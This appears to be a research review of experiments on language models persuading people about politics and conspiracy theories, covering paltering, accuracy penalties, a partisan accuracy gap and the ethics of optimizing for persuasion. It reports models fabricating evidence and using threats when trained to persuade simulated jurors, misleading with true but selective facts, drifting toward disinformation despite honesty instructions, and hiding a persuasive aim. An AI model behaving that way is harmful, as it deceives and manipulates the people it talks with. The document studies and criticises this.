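When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. As a result, people assigned to hear its case for the theory came away believing it less. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers can build a model that resists such instructions, but that current safeguards don't do this by default.

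Of the other three models, Claude had the highest estimated persuasive effect, and its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is another sign that a higher rate of false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive.

GPT-5.2's behaviour would be hard to extend to politics, because most policies are not true or false. To argue accurately about housing or pensions, a model would have to defend a legitimate position and get its facts right.

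Study 4 also tested whether the conversations affected what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody published anything. Five language models rated the stance of each post. After a conversation against the theory, the share of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably share a post opposing it rose by 22.2. After a conversation in favour of the theory, the share who would probably share a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. It did not change significantly with Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

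In conversations where the models did as instructed, arguing against theories shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for them. Costello and colleagues report a ratio of 28 to one, but that comparison is less fair because it includes all the conversations in which GPT-5.2 took the other side. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, that caution would offer little protection in an election, since votes are secret.

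### Misleading with true statements

Even under the truth constraint, the model used mostly true claims to raise belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. In the quarter of Study 3 conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 5 points.

Suppose a model argues that a city should make its buses free. It writes that free buses cost a neighbouring town only £2 million in the scheme's first financial year. This is true, but the scheme began ten months into that year and cost £12 million in the next. A checker that looks up the £2 million figure will find it in the town's accounts and give the claim a high score. But a reader will wrongly conclude that free buses cost the town about £2 million a year, which the model never wrote.

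*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways language models mislead. It distinguishes fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", in which framing or emphasis makes true statements misleading. Checking claims one at a time can detect only fabrication.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) shows how readily models do this, in an experiment without any false statements. It used 160 invented scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and public policy. Each came with six facts that counted as true, three in favour of a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations each summarized the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wanted more students.

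The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even the most affected model shifted its selection by about one fact per ten summaries. But the models put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. Their wording also became more favourable in all twelve configurations, for example by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

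The problem is probably worse in political persuasion than in these summaries. An omission is easy to notice when there are only six facts to report, but a model arguing about free buses has far more facts to choose from. However, Giannouris and colleagues had language models judge the wording and did not test whether the summaries misled human readers.

They could measure slant because they had fixed the relevant facts in advance. Real political arguments have no agreed list of relevant facts. One possible check is to ask what a typical reader would infer from a reply, then test whether that inference is accurate. This would catch the £2 million figure but still leave difficult cases, because everyone who argues for a position selects facts that support it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where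 there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

### Penalizing inaccurate claims

An instruction leaves it to the model to balance accuracy against persuasion. A developer could instead set the balance with a joint objective, a score that rewards both. In the best-of-k selection that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the participant saw whichever reply had the highest predicted effect on opinion. The simplest joint objective subtracts a penalty for errors:

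score = predicted opinion change − (penalty × number of inaccurate claims)

The penalty is how many points of opinion change an inaccurate claim must add to be worth including. The following invented example shows a choice among three replies that argue for free buses.

| Reply | Predicted change, in points | Inaccurate claims | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
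| One accurate figure, carefully explained | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Several figures, one of them exaggerated | 9 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| A long list of figures with three errors | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

With the low penalty, the participant receives the long list, which contains errors. Raising the penalty replaces the list with the single accurate figure and reduces the predicted effect from 12 points to 6.

If a fourth reply, built around the £2 million figure, had a predicted effect of 10 points, it would score 10 under either penalty and win both times, because it contains no inaccurate claims. Raising the penalty further would make no difference. The penalty could make paltering more common, because it removes competing replies that contain errors and leaves the misleading but accurate ones.

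The scoring rule has other loopholes. A vague claim is harder to fault than an exact one, so selection would favour vagueness. If the developer penalized the percentage of inaccurate claims instead of the number, a model could improve its score by adding obvious truths. Selection would also favour any false claims that the checker tends to miss.

The UK levers study allows a rough estimate of how much penalizing inaccurate claims would reduce political persuasion. At 0.17 to 0.30 points per claim, deleting the six or seven inaccurate claims from the conversations predicted to be most persuasive would lower their effect of 15.9 points by about 1 to 2 points. Replacing them with equally relevant true claims might lower it by almost nothing, since inaccurate claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones. This estimate assumes that the link between claims and persuasion is causal and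 that enough good replacements exist.

### Attempts to get both

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they trained a language model to argue about politics both persuasively and accurately, or checked its claims before sending them, and then measured the effect on people's opinions. The closest work comes from other settings.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had to persuade a larger one, playing a juror, to convict. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything the prosecutor made up.

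At first, the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for changing the juror's mind. One of the two main models raised a juror's probability of convicting from 10% to 59% before training, and from 10% to 96% afterwards. The number of things it made up also rose, from about one per trial to more than six.

The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of prohibited tactic in a trial, including false information, misrepresentation and threats. The juror's probability ran from 0 to 1, so a tactic had to add 30 percentage points to be worth using. This cut the number of prohibited tactics by 57% for one model and 55% for the other. But training increased the prosecutor's effect on the juror by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% without the penalty. The comparison is approximate because the prompts and the length of training also differed. The best results came from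 first training the models on clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini and then applying the penalty.

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics such as threats. False information and misrepresentation were harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty counted types of tactic, so a prosecutor who had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without increasing the penalty. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognize their own inventions. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but still used about as many prohibited tactics as before.

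The loss of persuasion may not carry over to human listeners. False information was among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the simulated juror's mind, but evidence from people suggests that false claims have no special advantage. A penalty for false claims should reduce persuasion less with listeners who respond equally well to the truth.

In the trial experiments, telling the prosecutor which tactics to avoid reduced their use at first, but the benefit faded once training rewarded only the juror's change of mind. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar weakness in election messages. They trained two small models to write campaign statements that simulated voters preferred, and told the models to stay truthful. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of statements that GPT-4o flagged as disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% after training, while the trained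 model's share of the simulated vote against the untrained one was 4 to 5 points above an even split. The increase in disinformation is small, but it happened despite the instructions. A truth constraint may therefore work well on a finished model, as in Study 3, but less well on one still being trained to persuade.

### Checking before sending

A developer can correct each reply before anyone sees it, without changing the model. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, a system that does this. A language model drafts a reply, and the system splits the draft into parts by purpose, such as telling an inspiring story. It then checks the claims in each part against a collection of documents. If it finds no support for a claim, it searches for a fact that serves the same purpose and rewrites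 the reply using that fact.

In one example, the model drafted a request for a donation to Save the Children using a story about Maria, a girl it had made up. PersuaBot replaced her story with one from the charity's website about two sisters.

In a test with 160 people, 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims had support in the documents, compared with 76.1% for GPT-3.5 alone. People rated PersuaBot's persuasiveness at 3.9 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's at 3.5. A chatbot that filters out unsupported claims without looking for replacements scored 3.1. With only 40 people per system, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that checking claims made PersuaBot less persuasive. The ranking also fits the idea that replacing an unsupported claim reduces persuasiveness less than deleting it.

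PersuaBot's test was easier than politics in two ways. Furumai and colleagues asked people how persuasive the chatbot seemed, not whether their opinions or donations had changed. The documents also came from the charity's own website, so a claim passed if the charity had made it. A campaign that checked its chatbot against its own manifesto could report an equally high score. A system that searches only for facts that support a chosen line of argument could also mislead people very effectively, because every claim it sends would be true.

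### An experiment that would settle it

The tools for a political test already exist. The researchers behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the UK study's automated checker on their chatbot's claims after the conversations had ended, and the same checker could run before each reply goes out. A good test would use one model, one information prompt and a wide range of policy statements, and randomly assign participants to:

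- a reply chosen at random from 12 candidates;
- the reply with the highest predicted effect on opinion;
- the reply with the best joint score, with a low penalty for some participants and a high one for others;
- the most persuasive reply after a system has replaced its inaccurate claims, using sources from both sides of the debate;
- a conversation about something non-political, as a control.

Checking takes time, and slow replies might reduce persuasion, so every group would need the same delay. The researchers would also have to measure accuracy with human fact-checkers and with a different checker from the one that chose the replies. Otherwise, they would reward replies that exploit the first checker's mistakes. People who know the subject could detect paltering by reading whole conversations and judging what was missing. Participants could also answer factual questions afterwards, such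 as how much free buses cost in a full year.

The experiment would need roughly 3,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, if final ratings vary by about 15 points around what people's first ratings predict, as in the UK levers study. In that study, selection by a reward model added less than a point to the persuasive effect of commercial models, so the effect of a penalty for errors could be too small to detect in them. Testing an open model such as Llama, which gained more, would show more clearly how much of the gain remains when errors are penalized.

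## Accuracy when arguing for the left and for the right

In the voter study, Lin and colleagues found that models made less accurate claims when arguing for the right-leaning candidates (Donald Trump, Pierre Poilievre and Karol Nawrocki) than when arguing for their opponents (Kamala Harris, Mark Carney and Rafał Trzaskowski). This partisan accuracy gap was very large in the United States and small in Canada, and its cause remains uncertain. Because of this gap, two rival campaigns could use the same model with the same instructions and still send voters different amounts of misinformation.

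### The size of the gap

Lin and colleagues used Perplexity's web-searching models to score, from 0 to 100, the accuracy of what the persuading models wrote. They compared average scores instead of counting claims below a cut-off, so a 10-point gap between the two sides' averages could come from a few badly wrong claims or from many slightly doubtful ones.

| Election | Model | How much lower the right-leaning side scored, in points |
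|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-4o with Perplexity | 22.5 |
| Canada | GPT | 2.9 |
| Canada | DeepSeek | 2.2 |
| Canada | Llama | 1.4 |
| Poland | GPT | 7.6 |
| Poland | DeepSeek | 5.0 |

(The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard prompt, and most of them come from simple arithmetic on the study's regression results.)

David Rand told Scientific American that models advocating for right-leaning candidates, "and in particular the pro-Trump model", made far more inaccurate claims. Models arguing for the right were less accurate in all three countries, but the American gap was about ten times the Canadian one. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe claims for the right as substantially more inaccurate across countries and models. That is true of the United States but too strong for Canada, where both sides averaged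 around 80 for accuracy and differed by one to three points.

Most of the American gap arose early in the conversation. Lin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of more than 8,000 messages. The fitted scores for the first message were about 88 for the model arguing for Harris and about 53 for the model arguing for Trump. By the fourth message, they were about 92 and 83.

The improvement of about 5.6 points per message is also some evidence against the idea that models become inaccurate because they run out of good facts. But these conversations were short and the prompt didn't ask for as much evidence as possible, so the models may never have run out.

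To test whether the gap was specific to one system, the researchers gave 12 other models the opening statements of 400 participants and scored each model's first reply. The models included Gemini Pro 1.5, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama. Replies arguing for Trump scored 48.7 points lower than replies arguing for Harris (95% interval 44.9 to 52.5). This is good evidence that the American gap was common to the models of the time. It is weaker evidence about whole conversations, because the original system did worst in its first message.

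### A ballot measure and the UK data

A gap in accuracy between arguments for different candidates may not extend to arguments about policies. Lin and colleagues also tested models arguing for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The median accuracy score was 90, and the two sides' average scores did not differ significantly. The difference was about 1 point, and the margin of error rules out a gap of more than about 3 points. Legalizing drugs usually has more support on the left, but it doesn't divide the parties as clearly as taxes or immigration do, so one such measure is a weak test.

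The UK levers study could provide a much better one, since its 707 statements cover a wide range of policies. But Hackenburg and colleagues focus their accuracy results on models, prompts and training methods rather than political sides, so those results neither replicate nor contradict the finding. Other researchers could reuse the data by asking a politically mixed group to label each position as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, then comparing the accuracy of the claims that models made for each. Many positions might be neither left-leaning nor right-leaning.

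### Unequal sources

Lin and colleagues suggest that models reproduce a difference in accuracy between the left-leaning and right-leaning text they learned from. If people who support right-leaning candidates write and share inaccurate claims more often, a model asked to argue like them will repeat more of those claims. Vargiu and Nai similarly refer to imbalances in what the models "know".

Independent evidence of a difference in what people share comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, including Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who studied Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags linked to more low-quality news sites than those who had shared pro-Biden ones. The difference remained when the researchers replaced fact-checkers' ratings of the sites, which might have been unfair, with ratings by politically balanced groups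 of laypeople. Earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues found that the average ratings of such groups agree with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agree with each other.

A language model's training text differs from links on Twitter because developers filter it and it includes encyclopaedias, books and news archives. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to trace the false claims in a model's arguments to their sources, or train otherwise identical models on different text.

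If unreliable training text is the cause, access to better sources should narrow the gap, and the results are consistent with this. The original system, which combined GPT-4o with Perplexity, had a gap of about 35 points in its first message, compared with 48.7 for the 12 other models, which appear to have answered without searching. It also had a higher average score than GPT-4o alone (66 against 54). But the checker was another Perplexity model, and a checker that finds the same web pages as the persuader will tend to rate its claims as accurate, which may explain some of the original system's higher score.

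### Candidates who are harder to defend

A simpler explanation is that the gap depends on the candidate. Some candidates have records or platforms that are harder to defend accurately, so a model told to defend them has to exaggerate or fail to complete the task. This would account for a large gap with Trump, a small one with Poilievre and none on psychedelics, which is the pattern the other explanations fit least well.

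The American models discussed either policy or personality, which allows a partial check on whether the accuracy gap arose only because Trump's character was hard to defend. If so, the gap should have nearly vanished in conversations about policy. In the first message, it was about 38 points when the model discussed personality and about 31 when it discussed policy. The difficulty of defending Trump's character therefore explains a little of the gap at most, though his policies could also have been harder to defend accurately than Harris's.

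Three pairs of candidates can't separate the effect of Trump from the effect of the United States. Training text contains far more about American politics, including more falsehoods, than about Canadian or Polish politics, so the source explanation could also explain a larger American gap. Comparing Trump with other Republicans would help. The gap should be much smaller for a little-known Republican governor if the problem is Trump, but similar if the problem is the quality of right-leaning text in general.

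### Models with leanings of their own

Models may also argue less well against their own political leanings. A model that usually gives left-leaning answers might have learned during training to write good arguments for the left but only caricatures of arguments for the right.

Several tests have found that chatbots lean left. Wulfsohn (2026) describes one by The Washington Post in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*. The Western Journal, a conservative site, gives the figures in *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026). ChatGPT's answers leaned left 80% of the time and right 3%, while Grok's leaned left 40% of the time and right 33%. Claude's answers leaned left 43% of the time and Gemini's 7%, and neither gave a right-leaning answer.

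Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to the same four products. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's mostly tilted right. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI used its own model to grade the answers, so these figures, too, depend on the checker's accuracy.

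However, a chatbot whose opinions lean to one side does not necessarily make errors that favour that side. It can favour higher taxes and still describe their effects accurately. The American policy research group Just Facts tested for errors directly, in a report that appears in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). It asked paid versions of the four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on the left or the right. One question was what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The correct answer was less than 1%, and the tempting wrong answers, 5% and 10%, were falsehoods from the left.

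| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the left | Correct on falsehoods from the right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75% | 94% |
| Gemini | 76% | 91% |
| Claude | 81% | 91% |
| Grok | 84% | 73% |

Press coverage made this result sound more certain than it was. McDonald and Miller (2026), in *Alarming study finds top chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods*, reported for Fox News that leading chatbots were more likely to repeat falsehoods from the left. Three of the four chatbots were, but only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers imply that about 67 questions targeted the left and 33 the right, so one answer could change a score on right-wing falsehoods by 3 percentage points.

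Just Facts registered its plan in advance and published its questions, which makes the test easy to examine. It also chose the questions and set the answers, some of which involved judgement. When asked whether the death rate in the main COVID-19 vaccine trials was higher among people who received the vaccine or the placebo, Claude chose the vaccine. The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Just Facts counted "about the same" as correct and Claude's answer as a right-wing falsehood. More importantly, nothing ensured that the questions for the two sides were equally difficult. If the left-wing misconceptions were harder to spot, an unbiased chatbot would also have got more of them wrong.

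Neither kind of test strongly supports the leanings explanation. Gemini was the most balanced chatbot in The Washington Post's test but had the second-largest difference in the Just Facts test. Grok leaned slightly left in one test and right in two. If a model's leanings determined how accurately it argued, the gap should vary with those leanings, but all 12 models in the voter study had a gap in the same direction. However, the slant tests covered 2026 products, while the voter study used models from 2024 and early 2025. A proper test would measure the leanings and the advocacy of the same models.

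### A checker that leans left

The gap could also come partly from the checker. A model that leans left might let errors in Harris's favour pass and fault similar errors in Trump's. It might also search mostly left-leaning sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that search-enabled models checking facts cited PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. The company NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible, but the overall mix leaned left, and credible outlets with a shared leaning can still differ from others in which claims they examine. In the same research, the best setup scored 0.90 with curated evidence, compared with 0.27 without it, on a standard measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

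If the checker shared the misconceptions that ChatGPT repeated most often in the Just Facts results, it would pass left-wing falsehoods and make the gap look larger than it was.

The examples of American scores that Lin and colleagues published also suggest that the checker lowered some scores for one-sidedness, which doesn't make a claim false. It gave 20 out of 100 to a paragraph defending Trump's support for school choice, partly because the paragraph left out the criticism that such policies can take money from public schools. It gave 100 to a paragraph that cited a Pew survey about women as presidents and called Harris a compelling choice for people who want honest leadership.

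These examples are too few to show a bias, and some point the other way. One paragraph praising Harris's honesty scored 0 because the checker rated it subjective and heavily biased, while a paragraph that favoured Trump's tax policies scored 95 even though the checker flagged its slant. The examples do show that the scores measured balance as well as accuracy. The checker also scored whole paragraphs, so one loaded sentence could lower the score of several true ones.

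The Canadian experiment offers further, but weak, evidence that the checker may have penalized one-sided praise of Poilievre more than one-sided praise of Carney. When the researchers told models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap grew from 2.2 points to 7.2, although there should have been fewer facts to get wrong. Such a bias would produce this result, but in the Polish experiment the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 5.2 under the same instruction.

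In one of their own two checks, Lin and colleagues had Perplexity's Sonar Pro rate 207 online articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its scores correlated with the professionals' average at 0.79, while the professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. This shows that Sonar Pro can judge news articles well, but a different Perplexity model, Sonar Huge, checked the American conversations, and it was judging campaign arguments.

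In the other check, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans read 80 statements from the American conversations together with the checker's evaluations. On average, they agreed with the evaluation of every statement, including the harsh evaluations of pro-Trump statements. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the checker can't explain the gap. They are probably right about the direction of the gap, because a group that was almost half Republican should have disagreed more with a checker that was badly unfair to Trump.

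The check is less convincing about the size. Average agreement was fairly mild, at 4.37 on a 6-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. Participants also saw the evaluation before giving their view, and a confident, factual explanation from an AI model is the kind of text that changes people's minds. Ratings made without seeing the evaluations would have been independent evidence.

### Separating the explanations

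More than one of these explanations may be correct, so a good experiment would change one possible cause at a time and measure how much the gap shrinks. The models could argue for many candidates from each party, and for policies not tied to any candidate. Experts from both sides would first agree on the same number of true, relevant facts for each candidate and policy.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result if this cause matters |
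|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sources | Give some models the agreed facts and let others rely on memory | The gap shrinks for models with the facts |
| Particular candidates | Replace Trump with other Republicans, or with a policy | The gap shrinks without Trump |
| The model's leanings | Train copies of one model to lean left or right, using text without factual claims | The gap shrinks or reverses in the right-leaning copy |
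| The checker | Give it pairs of claims with the same error and opposite party labels | It scores one side's errors more harshly |

A matched pair for the last test might concern two governors, one from each party, under whom state wages rose by 2%. If a model claims a 5% rise for each, the claims are equally wrong, and a fair checker should give them the same score. The pairs would also need to include vague praise and selective but true statements, because the published examples suggest that the checker's standards are least clear for these.

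This test should come first, because until the checker has passed it, part of any measured gap could be measurement error. It would be inexpensive, since it needs no conversations with voters. Professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople could score the same pairs, with party labels hidden where the wording allows.

### Why a gap in accuracy need not be a gap in persuasion

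The experiments on falsehood suggest that voters mostly don't discount false claims, and in the voter study the less accurate side had no consistent disadvantage. In Canada, the model for Poilievre had a slightly larger effect on stated votes than the model for Carney. In the United States, the model for Trump raised the stated likelihood of voting among his own supporters by 2.6 points, and the model for Harris raised it among hers by 2.4. The Harris model increased stated votes for its candidate by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it, and the Trump model by 1.4, but the margins of error overlap.

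The candidates also differed in how well voters already knew them and in how many voters were open to changing their minds. Either difference could hide an effect of accuracy or be mistaken for one, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that inaccuracy helped the right.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that persuasion fell when people had read that ChatGPT favoured the other party, even though the instructions on accuracy stayed the same. A model's slant can also influence people when the model has not been told to persuade them. Jillian Fisher, a University of Washington researcher quoted in The Western Journal, found that people of either party tended to mirror a biased model's views after a few interactions.

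The accuracy gap would matter more if developers required models to argue truthfully. In the United States, the requirement would remove more claims from arguments for Trump than from arguments for Harris. If the model could replace them with accurate claims that were equally relevant, both sides might remain about as persuasive as before. Otherwise, the requirement would weaken arguments for Trump more, just as the truth constraint weakened arguments for conspiracy theories more than arguments against them.

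## Should language models be optimized for political persuasion?

Optimizing a language model for political persuasion means training it, or choosing among its replies, based on how much the replies change people's political opinions. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues used best-of-k selection in the UK levers study, sending participants whichever reply had the highest predicted effect on their opinions. A campaign that tried 50 prompts on voters and kept the most persuasive one would also be optimizing, though more crudely.

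Writing an argument on request is different from optimizing a model for persuasion. If a student asks for the best case for a wealth tax, nobody measures whether the essay changes a reader's mind. Training can make this difference less clear. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a scoring sheet for requested arguments, on which vivid examples and emotional appeals count in an answer's favour. The main criterion is "whether a reader would be convinced". A developer who trained a model on such scores would reward a guess about persuasion rather than a measured change in opinion. But the student chose the position and knows that the essay is one-sided, so the risk of misleading anyone is smaller.

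A model can also change opinions as a side effect. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) report an experiment in which 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, most of them about policy and the rest about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade, yet about 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. A ban on optimizing models for persuasion would therefore not end chatbots' influence on political opinion.

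### The case against

Researchers have raised several worries that together make an argument against building such systems:

- Rewarding a model for changing opinions takes no account of whether its claims are true.
- Listeners can't reliably screen out false claims.
- The systems can reach many people cheaply.
- They would therefore mislead people on a large scale, so nobody should build them.

Jones and Bergen describe much of this risk. They worry that people might change their opinions more often, for worse reasons and with less regard for the truth, though they present this as only one possible outcome. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of why language models persuade, advises developers not to train models to be more persuasive to particular groups for harmful purposes. This advice is narrower than the conclusion above, which would rule out harmless purposes too.

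Training that rewards only opinion change does not reward truth. Wei and colleagues sorted the arguments in 8,800 conversations from simulated trials into 42 strategies. Logical argument was associated with a change in the juror's belief, but so were misrepresentation and false information. A reward for changing the juror's mind did not depend on which of these the model used, so training could favour whichever effective strategy the model found most easily.

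Training on trials also led the models to invent more facts when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice. The larger of the two main models invented more than twice as many as before. This is a reason to worry more about training than about best-of-k selection, which leaves the model unchanged and which a developer can switch off.

Developers can reward accuracy as well as opinion change, so the point about truth is a strong argument against rewarding opinion change alone, but not against every form of optimization. The loss of accuracy also varies. Selection by the reward model in the UK levers study made claims only slightly less accurate, whereas training in the simulated trials made fabrications much more common.

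The experiments on false claims support the point about listeners, at least when people don't already know the answer. But opponents and journalists also check what campaigns claim, which works well for a billboard and poorly for a private chat that no opponent sees. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for precaution partly because nobody reviews most conversations between people and AI systems. It adds that a chatbot can adjust its approach as someone responds and can persuade in small steps over a long period.

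The point about reach applies least to campaigns, since few voters reply to their chatbots, and most to AI companies, since the most popular assistants already have a huge audience. If the worry is mass influence, it makes most sense not to train general-purpose assistants to change people's opinions.

Even if all three points were true, whether anyone should build such a system would also depend on what people would otherwise have heard, and on whether a rule milder than a ban would prevent most of the harm.

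### Rational persuasion and manipulation

A model could make only true claims and still wrong the people it persuades. The objection from autonomy is that people are entitled to form political opinions through their own judgement, and that some ways of changing their minds interfere with this. The stakes are higher in politics because manipulation seems to undermine the consent that makes a democratic government legitimate (Noggle, 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*).

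The objection relies on a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion by AI as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output instead exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for example, may both cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body.

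Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. By their definition, a chatbot is likely to be manipulative if it conceals its aim and much less likely to be if it announces it. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are done openly.

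Michael Klenk's theory of manipulation fits optimization most closely. He holds that someone manipulates a person when they influence them without caring whether the method reveals reasons to think, feel or act in the intended way. A developer who selects a model's replies only by how much they change people's opinions does this. The replies may contain excellent reasons, but the developer would have chosen replies without them if those had changed opinions more.

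Klenk's theory counts against making opinion change the only test of a reply, but it allows optimizing among replies that have already passed a check for relevance and honesty. Similarly, it allows a charity to test two accurate leaflets and print the more effective one, because the charity has presumably already checked that both give people good reasons.

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and Jones and Bergen note that researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs at all. Holding the developer responsible also avoids this problem, because a developer who chooses what to reward certainly has both.

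The hardest case is persuasion with true but one-sided evidence. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna supports abortion rights and leaves out some facts about fetal development that might make Bob doubt her position, because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she says is true, and she believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, because he would want to judge on all the evidence he considers relevant and has no reason to expect her to hide some of it.

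That last condition matters most for politics. People expect a politician or salesperson to present one side, so they can discount the argument or look elsewhere. On Breakey's account, a chatbot that says it works for a candidate is like the politician, but an assistant that people believe is neutral is in Anna's position. The models in the UK levers study were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A campaign that copied this instruction would deny voters the warning that makes one-sided argument acceptable.

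Breakey also excuses speakers who leave out awkward facts when they have time only for their strongest points. This excuse weakens as a discussion gets longer, and it hardly applies to a model that writes 300 words in under a second.

### Whether a flood of facts is rational persuasion

The information prompt was the most persuasive in the UK levers study, which is less troubling than if frightening people had worked best. But an optimized model could still fall on the wrong side of the distinction, because it can present relevant facts faster than people can think about them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI made roughly six factual claims per message, and few people could check that many before replying.

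Suppose a shopkeeper opposes a bus lane because delivery vans won't be able to stop. A model gives 37 true facts about bus lanes, two of which are about deliveries. If those two facts change the shopkeeper's mind, the persuasion is rational, though the other 35 facts were unnecessary. But the shopkeeper might instead assume that a case with so many facts must be sound. The model would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as manipulation if it also damages the shopkeeper's ability to decide.

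Philosophers have described other ways accurate information could mislead. In a 1996 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle describes drawing someone's attention away from what matters most to their choice as a form of manipulation. Thirty-five facts about journey times and air quality could distract someone worried about deliveries in this way. Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulation can also wear down a person's resistance, so that they form an intention that doesn't reflect their considered values.

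The existing experiments can't show whether people are persuaded by the number of facts or by how many of them address their own concerns. A better test would keep the number of facts constant and vary how many are relevant to the participant's concern. If irrelevant facts worked as well as relevant ones, the effect would come from the number of facts.

Researchers could also ask participants a week later why they changed their minds. Jones and Bergen, following Susser and colleagues, say that rational persuasion leaves people understanding how and why their beliefs changed, so that they can endorse the result. A participant meets that standard if they remember the point about deliveries and still accept it after hearing the best reply, but not if they remember only that the chatbot seemed to know a lot.

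Until someone runs such tests, we shouldn't call persuasion rational just because it uses many facts. A model rewarded only for changing opinions would keep adding facts as long as they helped change opinions, whether people were weighing the facts or giving in to them.

### The case for

The main argument in favour starts from the fact that the human campaign messages AI would replace are often misleading. Campaigners refined their methods long before language models existed. Noggle gives two famous American examples. In 1964, the "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and implied that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. In 1988, the "Willie Horton" advertisement attacked Michael Dukakis over a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison in Massachusetts.

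A chatbot that gives a voter 20 claims about Goldwater's record, 14 of them true, might be an improvement on these. The voter would learn more true facts and could ask questions, but would also read six false claims. Whether AI would be more truthful than a human campaigner depends on the model, since accuracy varied widely in the expert comparison.

The comparison is less favourable when the chatbot replaces something better than an advertisement. A voter who asks a general-purpose assistant about pensions would otherwise have read a news article or an official website. If the company had optimized the assistant to change opinions on pensions, the voter would get advocacy instead of information, probably without knowing it. The replacement argument therefore supports, at most, optimizing campaign chatbots for persuasion.

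Competition between campaigns also weakens the argument. El and Zou argue that competing for an audience pushes models towards dishonesty. In their simulation of social media, training raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The audiences were language models, so the figures may not apply to people, but real campaigns also compete for an audience. If every campaign optimizes because its rivals do, existing optimization is part of the problem.

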